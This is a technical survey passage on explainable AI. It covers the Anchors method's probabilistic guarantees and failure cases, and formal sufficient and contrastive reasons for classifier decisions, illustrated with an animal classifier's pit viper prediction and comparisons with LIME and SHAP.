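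With B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the explanations in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Explanations for large language models take longer. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation for Llama 3 8B on a sentiment task. Their variant reuses partial rules from similar inputs, which cut the average to 59 seconds but lengthened the rules from 4.3 conditions to 5.4.

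The method aims to return a rule that satisfies

P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability reflects the randomness of the sampling. With τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, at most about one run in twenty should return a rule whose true precision is below 95 percent. The precision inside the brackets is defined over inputs drawn from D, so the guarantee doesn't extend to any other distribution. Users can also weaken the guarantee by raising δ. Yu and colleagues report using δ = 0.6, which leaves only 40 percent confidence that a rule meets the threshold.

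### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested Anchors with simulated users. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each of three datasets, covering incomes, re-arrests of released prisoners, and loans. They then applied explanations of some cases to a separate test set. Depending on the model and dataset, the anchors correctly predicted the model's output for an average of 93.4 to 99.7 percent of the test cases that matched them. Two of the nine averages were slightly below the 95 percent target.

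A simulated user who applied each LIME explanation to every test case was right 65.7 to 81.0 percent of the time. This test is harsh because LIME's explanations are supposed to be local. A second simulated user therefore applied LIME only where its formula gave a high enough probability, with the cut-off tuned on the test set to match the precision of Anchors. LIME then had higher coverage than Anchors in five of the nine combinations and lower coverage in four, although real users could not have tuned the cut-off this way.

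The user study had 26 participants, all students with some training in machine learning. Before and after seeing explanations, they tried to predict the models' outputs on the income and re-arrest data, and another model's answers to questions about two images. They could also reply "I don't know". The table gives percentages after one explanation, and "correct" refers only to the cases where participants made a prediction.

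| Task | Correct, LIME | Correct, Anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Re-arrest | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Image 1 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Image 2 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

Participants given an anchor answered about half as many questions as those given a LIME explanation, but on three of the four tasks the answers they gave were right much more often. The exception was the re-arrest data, where LIME users were just as accurate and answered twice as many questions. A second explanation narrowed the gap on the income data, where accuracy was 89.9 percent with LIME and 87.4 percent with Anchors. After one explanation, participants took between a third and two thirds as long per prediction with Anchors as with LIME. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred Anchors.

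These results support the claim that stating a rule's scope helps people avoid overconfident predictions. But each participant saw only a few dozen test cases, so the results don't show that the rules have no exceptions.

### What the threshold allows

Ribeiro and colleagues informally introduce an anchor as a rule under which changes to the instance's other values "do not matter", but immediately add that the prediction is "(almost) always the same". The formal definition requires only a precision of τ. If a rule leaves 20 binary features free and D gives all 1,048,576 combinations equal weight, a precision of 95 percent still allows about 52,000 of those inputs to receive another prediction.

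Precision also does not indicate where a rule's exceptions lie. Suppose a model with 21 binary features returns 0 if feature 1 is 0 or exactly one of the other features is 0, and returns 1 otherwise. The instance to be explained has every feature equal to 1. Under a uniform distribution, the rule "feature 1 is 1" has only 20 exceptions among 1,048,576 matching inputs, so its precision is above 99.99 percent. Yet those exceptions are the matching inputs most similar to the instance, and changing any one of the other 20 features changes the prediction. More queries would not fix this, because the rule would still be an anchor even if the analyst knew its precision exactly.

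The same example also supports the use of a threshold, because the only rule without exceptions lists all 21 values, which would tell the user very little. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) argues for tolerating some error on the same grounds, since a single condition may be right 99 percent of the time when the only perfect rule is the entire instance.

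*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no value can be dropped without losing that guarantee. An anchor only makes it highly probable that the prediction stays the same when the other features vary.

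Because anchors can have exceptions, two anchors with different predictions can match the same input, and at least one of them must be wrong about it. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this possible but unlikely. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, used an automated reasoner to search for such conflicts and found that Anchors does not prevent them. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested a higher precision threshold as a remedy, but in tests on 100 instances, *ReasonX* (2026) found that raising the threshold made the rules longer and reduced their coverage.

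### Rules that are longer than necessary

Some predictions need long rules. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the income model predicted that a man earned more than $50,000, with a probability of only 57 percent. Almost any change to his details reversed the prediction, and his anchor listed nine of his twelve feature values. Other long rules result from the search itself, as Blanc and colleagues show with a very simple model.

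Suppose that the model has 20 binary features and that D is uniform. The model returns 1 if two particular features, i and j, differ and 0 if they are equal, and it ignores the other 18. The values of i and j determine the prediction, so a perfect rule needs only two conditions.

In the first round of the greedy search, every one-condition rule has a precision of exactly 50 percent. This includes the rules for i and j, because knowing one of them doesn't help predict whether the other is equal to it. Precision therefore doesn't distinguish i and j from the 18 irrelevant features. If the search picks an irrelevant one, all the candidates in the next round tie at 50 percent again. This continues until the search happens to pick i or j. Adding the other then raises the precision to 100 percent, and the search stops.

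In the worst case, the search adds all 18 irrelevant features first, and the final rule lists all 20 feature values and matches only the instance being explained. If the search breaks ties at random, it takes seven rounds on average to pick i or j, so the average rule has eight conditions. A rule with eight conditions covers one input in 256, while the two-condition rule covers one in four. A reader of the longer rule would also assume that the irrelevant features affected the prediction.

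The candidates would tie even if the search used their exact precision, so sampling error does not cause the tie. The long rule also satisfies the guarantee, which does not limit a rule's length.

Beam search helps when there are few features. A beam of ten has a 76 percent chance of keeping i or j after the first round, and if it keeps either, it finds the short rule in the second. With 1,000 features, that chance falls to about 2 percent. Blanc and colleagues note that similar hard cases exist for beam search in general, and they offer an algorithm that provably finds short rules for most instances.

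### Later theory and other rule learners

Lopardo and colleagues published the first theoretical analysis of Anchors for text. They studied an idealised version that examines every possible rule, applied to models that count words and give more weight to rare ones. When it computes precision exactly, this version never includes a word that the model ignores, though the real software sometimes does because it relies on estimates. For linear models, the idealised version picks the words that contribute most to the prediction until it reaches the precision threshold.

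They also found that repeating a word can remove it from the explanation. In their example, a model labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". Suppose "good" appears once and "very" four times. If the rule contains only "good", the sampling deletes all four copies of "very" in one case out of 16. The precision is 93.75 percent, which is too low, so the rule must include "very" as well. With a fifth "very", the sampling deletes every copy in only one case out of 32. The precision rises to 96.9 percent and "good" alone is enough, even though the model still requires both words. In 100 runs of the official software on each version of the review, "very" usually disappeared from the rule when it occurred five times.

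When the model is very confident, many short rules pass the threshold, and the software picks among them more or less at random. For a logistic regression on Yelp reviews, Lopardo and colleagues compared the anchors with the words their theory predicts. The average Jaccard index was only 0.35 for all positive reviews, but 0.80 for those where the model's confidence was below 75 percent.

*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) replaces the step-by-step search with a constraint solver. The method queries the model on a random sample of inputs, and the solver finds the rule of at most k conditions that makes the fewest mistakes on the whole sample. A rule makes a mistake if an input that matches it gets a different prediction from the instance, or if an input that doesn't match gets the same one. A precise but narrow rule can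 therefore make many mistakes. Because the solver considers conditions jointly, ties like those in the example of i and j don't lead it to the wrong rule.

For d binary features and rules with at most k conditions, the method needs (2/ε²)(k ln d + ln(2/δ)) queries. With d = 20, k = 5 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is just under 15,000. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on matching inputs is then at most ε above the lowest that any rule of that length could achieve. However, this bound holds only on average over randomly chosen instances, and Koriche and colleagues warn that it can fail for a particular one.

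They compared their method with Anchors on neural networks trained on 25 datasets, using rules of up to five conditions and testing them on uniformly random inputs. Their rules had a lower error rate on every dataset. On census data, for example, the rate was 19 percent for their rules and 44 percent for Anchors. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because some of the rules they obtained from Anchors predicted a different class from the one the model predicted for the instance. Anchors took less than a second per explanation, while the solver reached its 60-second limit on most datasets and returned the best rule it had found by then. The theoretical bound assumes that the solver finds the best possible rule. Even that rule may be poor if the model is complicated. On a dataset of primary tumours, the solver's rules were wrong for 66 percent of the matching inputs.

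## What makes an explanation valid

An explanation is valid if it is true of the model for every input it covers. This is stricter than the Anchors threshold, which a rule can meet even with thousands of exceptions. An explanation that lists some of the instance's feature values is valid if those values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Such a list is called a sufficient reason.

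### Sufficient reasons

Let v be the instance, c = κ(v) its prediction and X a set of features. In the notation of Marques-Silva, X is a sufficient reason if

∀x ∈ F: [ xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X ] → κ(x) = c

In words, the model gives the same prediction for the instance and for every input in the feature space that matches it on all the features in X. The formula contains no probabilities and lets the features outside X take any value, although *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) adapts the definition to cases where only some inputs are possible.

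Shih and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides university admissions from four yes/no features: whether the applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam, and has good grades. It admits applicants whose calculated probability of admission is at least 50 percent. One rejected applicant has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has poor grades. The failed exam and poor grades are together a sufficient reason for the rejection, because the classifier would reject the applicant whatever the values of the other two features. Their four possible combinations give probabilities of 0.02, 0.16, 3.5 and 25.5 percent, all below the threshold.

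A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature from it destroys the guarantee. The applicant's reason, poor grades and a failed exam, is minimal. Without the failed exam, it would also cover an otherwise identical applicant who passed, whom the classifier admits with a probability of 56 percent. Without the poor grades, it would cover an otherwise identical applicant with good grades, whose probability of admission is 99 percent.

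Every prediction has at least one minimal sufficient reason. The complete list of the instance's values is always sufficient, because only that instance matches it. Removing superfluous values one at a time until none are left produces a minimal reason. A minimal reason is not necessarily the shortest, since a different set of features may give the same guarantee with fewer members.

A sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added to it. Every input that matches the longer list also matches the shorter one, so the model predicts c for it. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Precision, the measure that Anchors uses, is not monotonic, because adding a condition can lower it. Suppose a model with two binary features returns 0 only when feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0, and the instance is (1, 1). If all four inputs are equally likely, the empty rule has a precision of 75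 percent, but adding the condition "feature 1 is 1" lowers it to 50 percent.

Monotonicity also makes minimality much easier to test. A set of six features is minimal only if none of its 63 smaller subsets, counting the empty one, is sufficient. Marques-Silva points out that it is enough to test the six subsets that leave out one feature. If any of the 63 were sufficient, adding features back until only one was missing would give a sufficient set, which one of the six tests would detect.

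### Where the definition comes from

The idea is much older than its use in machine learning. In logic, an implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that together make the formula true, and a prime implicant is an implicant with no unnecessary conditions. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) mentions an earlier use in fault diagnosis, where engineers look for the smallest statements about a device's components that explain the device's behavior.

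Shih and colleagues applied prime implicants to classifiers in 2018, under the name "PI-explanations". They converted each probabilistic classifier, like the one for admissions, into a decision graph that assigns every input the same class as the classifier does, then computed the prime implicants from the graph.

Ignatiev and colleagues reached the same definition through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to assumptions that would explain it. In their 2019 conference paper on abduction-based explanations, the observation is the prediction, the possible assumptions are the instance's feature values, and the background knowledge is the model, written as constraints. An explanation is a minimal set of feature values that, together with the model, logically implies the prediction. Abductive explanation was already well known in logic, but they believed they were the first to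 apply it to machine-learning models.

The terms vary between papers. Darwiche and Hirth reserve "sufficient reason" for minimal sets, while Marques-Silva calls a minimal set an abductive explanation and any set that satisfies the formula a weak abductive explanation.

### The pit viper and the toad

In their later paper on checking heuristic explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues used Anchors to explain why the animal classifier labels the pit viper a reptile. Anchors returned the rule that if an animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, the model predicts "reptile".

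The data includes a toad that matches all four conditions. The toad has no tail, so amphibian's score is 0.0079. It has no venom either, so reptile's score is −0.0445. The other five classes score below −0.05, so the model returns "amphibian" and the rule is invalid. A hen also has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, but its feathers make the model return "bird".

Two of the rule's four conditions have no effect on the model, because none of its seven trees tests for hair or teeth. Replacing "no teeth" with "teeth" would give a rule with the same number of exceptions. The conditions about milk and fins matter because they rule out high scores for mammal and fish, but not for the other four competing classes.

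The model is simple enough that we can count the exceptions. The rule leaves eleven yes/no features and the number of legs free, so 12,288 inputs match it. For these inputs, the model returns "reptile" only if the animal has a backbone, no feathers, a number of legs other than six, and either a tail or venom. Of the matching inputs, 1,920, or about 16 percent, meet these conditions.

A longer list does guarantee the prediction: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Each of these six values gives a different rival class the lower of its two possible scores. The highest of those six scores is mammal's, at −0.0537. Reptile's score depends only on venom and is at least −0.0445, so reptile has the highest score by at least 0.009, whatever the other ten features are.

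The list is also minimal. Without the condition on feathers, milk, backbone, fins or legs, some matching input would give a rival class a higher score than reptile. The rival scores range from 0.109 to 0.311, while reptile never scores more than 0.029. The tail condition is also needed, though less obviously. Removing the snake's tail raises amphibian's score only to 0.0079, which is too low to beat reptile's score for a venomous animal. But the list has no condition on venom, so without the tail condition it would cover animals with neither a tail nor venom, which the model classes as amphibians. An analyst who changed the snake's features one at a time would miss this, because changing only the tail leaves the prediction the same.

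The condition "no legs" is stricter than the model requires, because the model tests only whether there are six legs. Sufficient reasons can only list the instance's own values, but Darwiche describes a more general kind of reason that allows ranges of values. In one example, a decision tree outputs yes for a person aged 42 with a body mass index (BMI) of 28. Because the tree divides BMI into intervals, the ordinary reason is that the person is at least 40 and has a BMI from 27 up to 30. The general reason is that the person is at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25. This gives the person a much better idea of where the boundaries lie.

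### Checking, repairing and reducing an explanation

Nobody needs to run the model on all 12,288 matching animals to test the Anchors rule. One call to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, is enough. Ignatiev and colleagues give the solver three sets of constraints:

- the model, with one constraint for each path through each tree
- the explanation, which here sets hair, milk, teeth and fins to "no"
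- the requirement that the prediction be different, meaning that reptile does not have the highest score.

If no input satisfies all the constraints, the solver has proved that the explanation is a sufficient reason. Ignatiev adds that solvers can record this proof so that others can check it independently. If some input does, the solver returns it as a counterexample, as with the toad. The analyst can then ask for more counterexamples to see when and why the explanation fails.

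An invalid explanation can be used to find a valid one. Ignatiev and colleagues start with all the instance's values, which together guarantee the prediction, and try to remove them one at a time. They remove a value only if a solver proves that the remaining ones still guarantee the prediction. They first try to remove the values that are not in the original explanation, to preserve as much of it as possible.

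Anchors left out twelve of the pit viper's sixteen values. The repair removes eight of these, including eggs and venom, and keeps the other four: no feathers, a backbone, no legs and a tail. It then removes hair and teeth from the four values in the Anchors rule and keeps milk and fins. The six remaining values form the reason described above. This procedure does not guarantee the fewest possible changes to the original explanation, and finding those is a harder problem.

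A valid explanation may contain unnecessary conditions. The animal classifier labels a bear a mammal, and "it has hair and produces milk" is a valid explanation of that prediction. The hair condition is redundant, because milk alone gives mammal a score of 0.3115 and no other class can score above 0.2853, the maximum for bird. Analysts can remove such conditions with the same one-at-a-time procedure, starting from the explanation instead of the whole instance.

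Ignatiev and colleagues call invalid explanations "optimistic" and redundant ones "pessimistic". Darwiche and Hirth describe an optimistic explanation as a sufficient reason with some of its conditions missing. The pit viper rule is worse because it has irrelevant conditions as well as missing ones.

### Plausibility, accuracy and fidelity

People may find an explanation convincing even though it is wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when the explanation has legal consequences. The Anchors rule for the pit viper is fairly plausible, since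 snakes have no hair or fins and don't produce milk.

A valid explanation can also seem implausible. Darwiche describes a neural network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in images of 256 pixels. For one image of a zero, three white pixels are a sufficient reason, meaning that the network returns "zero" for every image in which those three pixels are white, whatever the other 253 look like. No person would accept three pixels as grounds for seeing a zero, but the explanation is valid, and it exposes a weakness in the network that a more natural explanation might have hidden.

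Validity is also narrower than faithfulness. It concerns only which outputs the model returns for which inputs, so two models that agree on every input have the same sufficient reasons, even if they work differently inside. Because it is narrower, validity has an exact test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through indirect measures that rely on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

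An explanation can be valid even when the prediction is wrong. The animal classifier has no test that separates newts from lizards, so it labels a newt a reptile. "No feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, four legs and a tail" is a valid explanation of that mistake. It would help a user find the fault, because anyone who knows about newts can see that the list also describes an amphibian.

People may also confuse fidelity with validity. LIME explains a model through a simpler substitute, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines fidelity as how accurately the substitute imitates the model near the instance. Researchers usually measure fidelity as an average, and a good average can hide the inputs that make an explanation invalid.

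Suppose someone imitates the animal classifier with a copy that lacks the amphibian tree. The copy agrees with the original on 98.7 percent of the 196,608 inputs, all but the 2,560 that the original classifies as "amphibian". In the copy, five values guarantee "reptile": no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins and no legs. They don't guarantee it in the original, which classifies an animal with those five values but no tail or venom as an amphibian. An analyst who applied exact reasoning to the copy would therefore still get an invalid explanation of the original.

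### What claim do scores make?

Defenders of LIME and SHAP can object that sufficiency is the wrong test, because neither method is meant to ensure that the highest-scoring features guarantee the prediction. Some critics of SHAP draw the same distinction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, say that a set of features answers "Why?", while scores represent relative importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that when two scoring methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because each rests on its own assumptions. Such disagreement is common. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

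A list of scores is not a sufficient reason, so it cannot be valid or invalid as one. But the scores are informative about the model only if they imply something that could turn out to be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a check on an explanation is worthless unless it can refute that explanation.

An explanation can be invalid because its scores differ from the quantity the method defines. For example, a SHAP score estimated from a small sample may differ from the true Shapley value, and anyone who can compute the exact value can measure the error. This criterion is precise, but few readers have it in mind because it concerns an average over many altered inputs.

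LIME's scores and the constant term also give a predicted output for each altered copy of the instance. One query to the model can show how far off a prediction is. For the AND model, the prediction for the instance itself was 3/4, but the actual output was 1. LIME sets no margin of error, so the user has to decide how large an error would discredit the explanation.

Most readers probably assume that the features with the highest scores decided the outcome. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) likewise expects that the most important feature should be both the most necessary and the most sufficient for the prediction. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) tested sufficiency on credit and spam data by measuring how often SHAP's top features were enough to produce the model's output. The feature sets found by its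 own method were more informative than SHAP's sets of the same size. Létoffé and colleagues construct small models in which the only feature that matters for the prediction gets a SHAP score of exactly zero.

The animal classifier shows how correct scores can support a false conclusion. Its exact SHAP values attribute the reptile score entirely to venom. Yet the six features that together guarantee the prediction "reptile" do not include venom, and all six have SHAP values of zero. The values mislead only readers who want to know why the classifier chose reptile over the other classes.

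The objection therefore affects how to interpret tests of LIME and SHAP against sufficient reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues gave LIME the number of features in a minimal sufficient reason, then checked whether the features it selected guaranteed the prediction. A failure shows that users can't safely treat the selected features as a sufficient reason for the prediction, but LIME may still have calculated its coefficients correctly.

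Anchors is harder to defend in this way, because an if-then rule looks like a guarantee. Formally, though, an anchor only has to have high precision, so a single counterexample such as the toad doesn't refute it. Ignatiev accepts that one can defend such explanations as local to a particular instance, but questions how useful they then are to someone making a decision.

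## What it would take to give all the reasons

A valid explanation can still leave a great deal out. Writers on explanation call an explanation "complete" in at least four senses:

- It describes the whole system, as the table of seven trees does for the animal classifier.
- Its scores add up to the prediction minus a baseline (additive completeness).
- It gives a rule that is necessary as well as sufficient, so the rule matches every input that gets the prediction and no others.
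- It leaves out none of the instance's minimal sufficient reasons (completeness over reasons).

For mammals, we can give both a necessary rule and a full list of reasons for the animal classifier's predictions. The classifier labels every animal that produces milk "mammal". It never gives that label to an animal that doesn't, because reptile's score is then always higher than mammal's. "It produces milk" is therefore a necessary and sufficient rule for "mammal", and it is also the only minimal sufficient reason for labeling any animal a mammal.

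A set of rules can match exactly the inputs that get a yes and still omit some of the minimal sufficient reasons for a yes. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that returns yes if X and Z are true, or if Y is true and Z is false. If X, Y and Z are all true, "X and Y" is also a minimal sufficient reason, since it guarantees a yes whether or not Z is true, but it is not one of the two rules. Darwiche and Hirth point out that the 2018 algorithm of Shih and colleagues, although exact, could miss reasons of this kind.

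### The pit viper's two reasons

The repaired explanation of the pit viper listed no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Replacing the tail with venom gives another minimal sufficient reason. Venom fixes the score for reptile at 0.0290. Amphibian can then score at most 0.0079, and the five shared values keep every other class at −0.0537 or below.

To see that there are no others, we can change the snake's values and compare reptile's score with that of its strongest rival.

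| Change to the snake | Strongest rival | Rival's score | Reptile's score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add feathers | bird | 0.2853 | 0.0290 | bird |
| Add milk | mammal | above 0.3 | 0.0290 | mammal |
| Remove backbone | invertebrate | 0.1088 | 0.0290 | invertebrate |
| Add fins | fish | 0.1946 | 0.0290 | fish |
| Give it six legs | bug | 0.1842 | 0.0290 | bug |
| Remove tail | amphibian | 0.0079 | 0.0290 | reptile |
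| Remove venom | mammal | −0.0537 | −0.0445 | reptile |
| Remove tail and venom | amphibian | 0.0079 | −0.0445 | amphibian |

Each of the first five changes alters the prediction by itself, so every sufficient reason must include all five of those values. Removing the tail and the venom together also alters it, so every sufficient reason must include at least one of those two values. The two six-value reasons each contain the five required values and one of the other two, so no value can be dropped from either.

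### Contrastive reasons and duality

The table also supplies the snake's contrastive reasons. A set of features Y can change the prediction if

∃x ∈ F: [ xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y ] and κ(x) ≠ c

A set of features Y is a contrastive reason if changing only features in Y can change the instance's class, and no smaller set within Y can do the same. The pit viper has six contrastive reasons: feathers, milk, backbone, fins and legs, each alone, and tail and venom together. Not every change to these features has to change the class. For example, giving the snake six legs makes it a bug, but giving it four leaves it a reptile.

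Sufficient reasons answer "Why?" and contrastive reasons answer "Why not something else?". In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the full list of either kind of reason determines the full list of the other. Their proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1987 result about diagnosing faults. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a given list. The minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and vice versa.

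A set of values guarantees the prediction if changing only the other features cannot change the prediction. This holds exactly when the set contains at least one feature from every contrastive reason. For the pit viper, the set needs the five features that are each a contrastive reason alone, plus either the tail or the venom. Conversely, a contrastive reason must contain at least one feature from every sufficient reason. Each of those five features belongs to both sufficient reasons, so it is enough alone, while the tail belongs to only one and must be paired with the venom, which belongs to the other.

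### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

A feature is necessary for a prediction if it occurs in every minimal sufficient reason, relevant if it occurs in at least one, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. For the pit viper, the five shared features are necessary. Tail and venom are relevant but not necessary, and the nine features that no tree tests are irrelevant. These labels apply to a single instance rather than to the model. For a bear, milk is the only relevant feature, even though the model also tests tails and feathers. Marques-Silva notes that contrastive reasons give the same relevant features, because a feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one.

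Necessity is easy to test because, as Ignatiev and colleagues observe, a feature is necessary if and only if changing it alone can change the prediction. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, use this to show that necessary features can be found efficiently in any model with yes/no features, including neural networks. Someone with no access to the animal classifier's trees could find exactly which of the pit viper's features are necessary with 20 queries beyond the original one: one for each of the fifteen yes/no features and one for each of the five other possible numbers of legs.

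Relevance is much harder. The same 20 queries would not show that tail or venom matters, because changing either one alone doesn't change the prediction. To detect them, the person would have to change both at once, and in other models the combination might involve ten features. Capdevielle and Cifuentes describe relevance as hard to detect in general, which is why most work on it concerns simple models such as decision trees.

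### How one valid reason can mislead

Suppose a user receives only the reason that includes the tail. That reason is valid and has no superfluous conditions, but the user may still wrongly conclude that venom played no part, or that the snake would not have been classified as a reptile without its tail.

The reason the user receives can depend on the arbitrary order in which a procedure tries to remove features. The repair procedure in the previous section tried to remove venom before the tail. Venom was unnecessary while the tail remained, so the procedure removed it. If it had tried the tail first, it would have removed the tail and kept venom.

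Leaving out a reason can hide a classifier's bias. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has two minimal sufficient reasons: grades with the exam, and grades with the hometown. Someone who saw only the first would think that the classifier judges applicants on merit. The second shows that it doesn't always, since among women with good grades who failed the exam, it admits those from a rich hometown and rejects the rest.

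### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a prediction as all its minimal sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the pit viper, this simplifies to

no feathers AND no milk AND backbone AND no fins AND no legs AND (tail OR venom)

This formula covers 1,536 inputs, while each of the two sufficient reasons covers only 1,024. Multiplying out the bracket gives those two reasons, and the six parts joined by "and" correspond to the six contrastive reasons. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) establishes this correspondence in general.

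The formula can be far shorter than the list it replaces. Consider a decision tree with 41 yes/no features, arranged as 20 pairs and one left over. The tree tests the first feature of a pair. If the answer is yes, it moves on to the next pair. Otherwise, it tests the second feature and returns that answer. After the last pair, it returns the value of the leftover feature. For an instance where every feature is yes, a minimal sufficient reason consists of one feature from each pair and the leftover one, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. The complete reason contains each of the 41 features once: (x₁ OR y₁) AND … AND (x₂₀ OR y₂₀) AND z. There are only 21 contrastive reasons.

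Darwiche and Hirth use the complete reason to decide when the word "because" is justified. By their definition, a classifier makes a decision because of certain values only if those values are the sole minimal sufficient reason. The model classifies the bear as a mammal because it produces milk, but we cannot say that it classifies the pit viper as a reptile because of any particular set of values. We can say that the model would still return "reptile" if the snake had no tail, because it would have venom and the five shared values, which would then be the only reason left.

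They call the complete reason necessary and sufficient for explaining the decision on an instance, but other inputs can get the same prediction without satisfying it. In another of their examples, a classifier admits Greg because he passed the exam and either has applied before or has work experience. Susan has not applied before and has no work experience, but she gets in because she passed the exam and has good grades. She doesn't satisfy Greg's complete reason, so the classifier admitted them on different grounds.

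In the same way, a four-legged lizard doesn't satisfy the pit viper's complete reason, which requires "no legs". Darwiche's more general kind of reason, which allows sets of values, would replace this with "not six legs". The formula would then cover all 7,680 inputs that the model classifies as reptiles, so for this model, the full explanation of the pit viper's classification also describes the whole class.

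### How to list every reason

Duality provides a way to find all the reasons without testing every set of features. Ignatiev and colleagues adapted existing algorithms for analysing contradictory constraints to do this.

1. Propose a minimal set of features that hits every contrastive reason found so far and does not contain any sufficient reason already found.
2. Ask a solver whether the instance's values for those features guarantee the prediction.
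3. If they do, record the set as a minimal sufficient reason.
4. If they don't, the solver returns a counterexample. Reduce the features on which it differs from the instance to a contrastive reason, and record that.
5. Stop when no further set can be proposed.

Each proposal yields a new reason of one of the two kinds. For the pit viper, six proposals fail and yield the six contrastive reasons, while two succeed and yield reasons of the other kind, so the search ends after eight proposals.

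Ignatiev and colleagues listed every reason for every distinct instance in six datasets, using boosted trees with 50 trees per class. The table gives the average number of reasons per instance.

| Dataset | Minimal sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Spam | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Income | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Re-arrest | 16.4 | 21.1 |
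| German credit | 59.2 | 66.8 |

A person could read two reasons for a loan decision but could hardly read 59 for a credit rating. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) reports that one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient reasons under a single decision tree, some of which had little in common. The paper also proves that the number can grow exponentially with the size of the tree, even if we count only the shortest reasons. Contrastive reasons for a decision tree are easier to handle, because an algorithm can compute all of them in polynomial time.

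Audemard and colleagues conclude that a single reason isn't informative enough and that the full set, when huge, is hardly intelligible. They propose summaries instead. One lists the necessary features and the relevant features. Another gives each feature's explanatory importance, the share of minimal sufficient reasons that contain it. For the pit viper, this share is 1 for each of the five shared features, 1/2 for tail and for venom, and 0 for the rest.

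Summaries lose information about how features combine. If three features are relevant and none is necessary, any one of them may be enough for the prediction, or any two may be required. A list of relevant features is the same in both cases, but explanatory importance differs (1/3 for each feature in the first case and 2/3 in the second).

Some reasons may not be worth listing. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* shows that ignoring dependencies between features can greatly increase the number of redundant reasons. The paper discards these by comparing which instances each reason covers.

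In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) summarise reasons across images, using concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" instead of pixels. They erase concepts from a vision model's internal representation to see whether its prediction changes. They then list the minimal reasons for each image and count how often each one recurs. A few short reasons, such as "harbour" for pictures of ships, accounted for most of the images in a set. To make the search feasible, they assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it, so their reasons are less certain than those for the pit viper.

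### Do people want all the reasons?

Giving all the reasons may be the wrong aim. People ask why one thing happened instead of some particular other thing, according to Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research on explanation, which Ignatiev and colleagues quote. Someone who asks why the pit viper is a reptile and not an amphibian needs to hear about its tail and venom. Feathers and fins are irrelevant to that question, although every sufficient reason includes both.

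Brevity matters too. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) compares kinds of explanation by their number and length. Some explanations name values whose replacement with any others would change the class, while others spell out each possible change. The paper favours the first kind because they are compact and usually few. Ignatiev and colleagues likewise suggest that users may prefer contrastive reasons because they tend to be smaller than sufficient ones.

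One experiment shows that a few short reasons can reveal a fault in a model without a full list of reasons. The model was trained to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. SHAP gave high scores to pixels at the edges of the images without indicating why. Many of these pixels turned out to be contrastive reasons by themselves, meaning that changing one of them was enough to reverse the prediction. The fakes often had a few grey pixels at the edge, and the model had learned to use them to identify fakes.

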